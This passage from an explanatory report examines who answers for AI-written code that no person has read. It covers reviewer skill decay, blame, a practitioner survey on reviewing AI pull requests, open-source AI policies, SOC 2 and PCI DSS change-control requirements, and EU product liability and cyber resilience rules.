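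Engineers may not need to read everything to stay in practice. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who let a device remember things for them did worse on a surprise memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people had to use the device but knew the test was coming. Reviewers who know they will have to explain a change to a colleague may likewise learn more from it. The random audits described earlier could also provide practice. If ten engineers share an audit of 300 low-risk changes, each reads 30. The team could add a few old changes with known faults to see whether people still find them.

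Junior engineers have a different problem, because they have no old skill to maintain. Besides reporting defects, human reviewers ask questions and share knowledge about the project, and a beginner whose changes get only an AI review receives less of both. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people with AI scored lower at every level of experience, but those with seven years of experience had learned to program before the assistant existed. A company can rely on these experienced engineers for a long time without training replacements, and its counts of merged changes will look the same until they leave.

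## Who is answerable for code that no person has read?

A company is answerable for its software even if no person has read the code. Neither the compliance standards that software companies cite most often nor the EU's new product laws require people to read every change. But someone has to read the code before the company can reliably explain a fault in it. It is also unfair to blame employees for missing a fault they had no real chance to find.

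### Four kinds of answerability

Suppose a customer of the online bookshop changes the invoice number in her browser and sees a stranger's invoice. An agent wrote the page, an AI reviewer approved it, and Sam, the developer who set the task, merged it without reading the diff. The customer wants to know how this happened and who has seen her own invoices. The shop needs someone to fix the page, and Sam's manager wants to know whose fault it was. If the customer has a legal claim, someone has to pay.

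| Kind of answerability | Does someone have to read the code? | Is a named owner enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the change | Yes, but possibly only after the fault appears | No |
| Repairing it | Not for a rollback; usually for a lasting repair | Only for a rollback |
| Professional blame | Only if reading it was that person's job | Only if the owner could have prevented the fault |
| Legal liability | Usually not | Yes, and the owner can be a company |

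Sam can ask an agent for an explanation, but he can't vouch for it until he or a colleague has checked it against the code. He can take the page offline in minutes without understanding its code, and an agent may well write the missing check. He then has to make sure that no other page has the same gap, which takes longer if nobody knows the code.

Blame depends on what the shop had asked Sam to do. If it had told him to read every diff and given him time to do it, he was wrong to merge one unread. If it had told him to rely on the AI reviewer, whoever made that rule is more to blame than he is.

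### Blame without control

Foster argued for human sign-off because, after an outage, someone must be able to say that they reviewed the change and missed the bug. A person who approved the change without reading it can't truthfully say that. Their approval gives the company someone to blame but doesn't make the company any more likely to catch the bug.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. Her examples include accidents in aviation and nuclear power.

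A company can put its engineers in this position just by giving them too much to approve. Suppose an engineer has to approve 40 agent-written changes a day, each 100 lines long. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take ten hours, before any other work. If the engineer also can't refuse without holding up a release, the approvals show very little about the code.

One reply is that an owner can answer for the process instead of for each change. The head of a large engineering group can't read everything the group writes, but is still responsible for its rules and for noticing when they fail. At the bookshop, someone decided that an AI could approve the invoice page without a human reviewer. That person could have required a human to review any page that shows personal data, or a test that tries to open another customer's invoice. It is fair to ask why they required neither.

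This reply works only if the owner can change the process. A manager who can't add checks, slow down merging or switch off AI approval is in the same position as the overloaded engineer. Vercel's conditions for stopping its trial gave its staff some of this control. Ona also provides some by requiring a named executive to approve changes to its agent's instructions. Owners also need to know how well the process is working, which is hard if the company tracks no code review metrics.

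Even a capable process owner may not know why a page lacks a permission check. A company that wants quick explanations therefore also needs people who know particular parts of the code, such as the code owners Anthropic keeps for the core of Claude Code.

### What reviewers want from an owner

People who review AI-written changes mostly want an owner who understands the change and will look after it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, published in October 2026, reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries by researchers at the University of Saskatchewan. The researchers emailed developers from open-source projects, including some known to receive agents' pull requests, and advertised on LinkedIn. Seventy-eight percent of respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

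The researchers described eight types of change that had passed their automated checks. They asked how willing respondents would be to accept each one without further explanation, first if a person had written it and then if an AI had. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for four of the types.

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
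| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for reorganised code. Passing tests can't fully show that reorganising code left the program's behaviour unchanged, so reviewers may depend more on someone to vouch for it. Most respondents wanted an explanation for security-sensitive code, whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers treat the differences as upper bounds, because the question about AI always came second and emphasised human explanation more.

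When respondents chose from a list of conditions for starting to review an AI-authored change, 41.8 percent picked evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32.2 percent picked an explicit statement of ownership. More picked passing tests (66.5 percent) and a clear description (56.9 percent). A list can suggest answers, but respondents had also raised ownership in their answers to earlier open questions. One wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". Another saw nothing new in the problem, because a person submits every pull request at their workplace and is responsible for it whether or not AI wrote the code.

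Many of these reviewers would want more than a name. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would then disappear, 55.6 percent would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change before giving it a review. Only 12.6 percent would close a pull request just because it looked like unmodified AI output.

The researchers think that disclosing the use of AI is too weak a safeguard. They propose a "stewardship trace", a record of what the agent generated, what a person revised, which checks they ran, which assumptions remain unresolved and who will maintain the result. An agent could write much of this record, so it would help most if a reviewer could question the person responsible for it. Respondents seem to agree, since 82.4 percent rated a newcomer's professional response to initial feedback as highly or extremely influential, while 23.4 percent said the same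 of an active GitHub profile.

The survey recorded what practitioners said they would do, and they may be less patient when many reviews are waiting. It also covered changes that people review, so it doesn't show whom the practitioners would hold responsible for a change that only an AI had approved.

### What open-source projects demand

Some projects have turned these expectations into rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Most of these policies permitted AI-assisted contributions (78 percent) and required human involvement (74 percent), and about half required disclosure (51 percent). The researchers found no policy in the other 882 projects.

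The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-assisted code. Its *AI Coding Assistants* document, as it stood in November 2026, requires the person who submits the code to review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for the contribution. It also includes the rule "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." A contributor uses that tag to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, and only a person can legally do so.

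The kernel's rule therefore imposes two duties. The certificate covers where the code came from and whether the contributor may submit it, so someone could sign it honestly without knowing whether the code works. The duty to review addresses that problem, but maintainers can't tell from a tag whether the submitter read the code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy came out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, where the developer Sasha Levin promised to write it down but didn't commit to enforcing it. The version that appeared with Linux 7.0 also asked contributors to name the AI tool and model in an "Assisted-by" tag.

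The kernel's document now includes instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs. An assistant has to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write and test a fix, and state what it couldn't test. It must never send anything to the maintainers itself. A person has to look at the result first, which gives the maintainers somebody to question.

SQLite, a database built into many other programs, is stricter. On 27 May, Willison (2026), in *207 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, quoted its instructions for agents: "SQLite does not accept agentic code." The developers had recently removed the word "currently" from that sentence. They still welcome bug reports from agents if they include a test case that reproduces the bug, and agents may attach a possible fix as documentation.

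SQLite's caution is partly about pull requests in general. The project accepts none without prior agreement or legal paperwork that places the code in the public domain. Its developers may study a well-written pull request as a proof of concept, but they rewrite the change themselves, so someone on the team knows the code and can explain and repair it. Rewriting takes far more time than reading a diff, and few companies could do it for every change their agents propose.

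An open-source project can be permissive when its own maintainer runs the agents. Sumner merged the agent-written Rust version of Bun, a JavaScript tool, after reading only part of the code. He is still answerable in most of the ways that matter to Bun's users, because he published an account of the faults that got through and his team fixed the ones it knew about. He also knew the original program well. Maintainers would have no such assurance from an outside contributor who submitted a million lines of agent-written code.

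### Do compliance standards require a human reviewer?

Vercel disputes the common assumption among companies that their auditors insist on human review. It argues that two widely used standards require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review", and their wording mostly supports this. Changes must be authorised, documented, tested and approved in a consistent way that an auditor can check. Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance helped design its system from the start, and the company says it stayed compliant with SOC 2 throughout.

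In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor assesses how a service company protects its customers' data, using the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). A company meets criterion CC8.1, which covers changes to software, if it "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to meet its objectives. The criterion doesn't mention code review or a human reviewer.

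The criteria come with "points of focus", which describe what a good process usually includes. Two of them fit agent-written code quite well: a process to authorise a change before development starts and a process to approve it before release. A person could authorise the task and an AI reviewer could approve the result.

The AICPA revised the points of focus for its Trust Services Criteria in 2022. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says the revision stresses segregation of duties, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) lists only two new points on managing changes, covering software patches and resilience. Both firms could be right if the AICPA reworded an older point to include segregation of duties. Either way, the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) explains that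 the points of focus are only considerations and that the criteria themselves haven't changed since 2017.

Segregation of duties is harder to judge when agents do the work. Suppose Sam tells one agent to write a change and another to review it. If he can also edit the reviewer's instructions, he can in effect approve his own work, even though his name isn't on the approval. Using a different model for the review wouldn't solve this. The bookshop would have to stop Sam from changing the reviewer's instructions without someone else's approval.

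PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, is more specific. *Just Published*, from PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, says that version 4.0.1 is the only active version after 31 December 2024. Under requirement 6.2.3, companies must review custom software before release, using manual processes, automated processes or both, according to the standard's guidance as reproduced on the unofficial site WithPCI.

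According to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds conditions that apply only when code is reviewed manually. The reviewer must know about secure coding and review techniques and must not be the code's author. Management must also review and approve the change before release.

Read literally, these conditions apply only to manual reviews, so a company that uses only automated review avoids them. In a system like Vercel's, the risky changes that people read would need both an independent reviewer and management approval, if those changes fell under the standard. A company using such a system would also have to persuade its assessor that the AI reviewer does what the standard expects of an automated one.

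The rule assumes the author is a person. Sam could be the independent reviewer of the code he asked for if the agent counts as its author, but a colleague has to review it if Sam does. Agarwal and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they counted independent reviews on GitHub.

PCI DSS also has a role for someone who answers for a release without having reviewed the code. The approving manager can be anyone who is formally accountable for release control and is neither the author nor the reviewer. Their approval is meant to stop people from bypassing the review. The manager answers for the process only in this narrow sense, which here depends on another person having read the code.

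Vercel also claims that AI approval improved its records. Its human approvals often had no comment, whereas every pull request now has a written risk assessment. An auditor can learn more from an assessment than from an approval without a comment. But the assessment records only what a model concluded, and a wrong conclusion would look just as well documented. A human approval, even without a comment, at least identified a person the auditor could question.

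Vercel doesn't publish an auditor's view of the new process. "Compliance frameworks" is a broad term, and some rules may be stricter. Meta, for instance, excludes code subject to financial-reporting law from its automated approvals. A company may also have promised customers, or written in its own policies, that a second engineer approves every change. It would have to change that commitment before letting an AI replace the second engineer.

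### What EU law demands of software makers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker must compensate people for certain kinds of harm that a defective product causes, even if the maker was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

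The Directive doesn't require anyone to read source code. A company can't escape liability by showing that a careful engineer approved the change, and it isn't automatically liable because nobody did. A company that has an agent write its program is still the program's maker. A maker can defend itself by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but that would be hard to show for a missing permission check.

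Records of review can still matter in court. Judges can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and they can presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. A company can therefore defend itself better if it can show how it tested and reviewed a change, whether a person or an AI did the review.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for their work. An app that wipes a family's photographs could fall under it. The bookshop's invoice leak wouldn't be covered by itself, though the customer may have a claim under data-protection law. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

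The Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. Makers have to assess the security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and test and review their security regularly. The Act doesn't require a person to do the reviewing. Under the Act as adopted, most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

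The Act's rules on fixing vulnerabilities may be harder to meet when no one has read the code. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From December 2027, makers must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. A company that starts selling an agent-written program in January 2028 will usually have to provide security fixes until at least January 2033. By then, the model that wrote the program will probably be out of use, and the engineer who set the task may have left.
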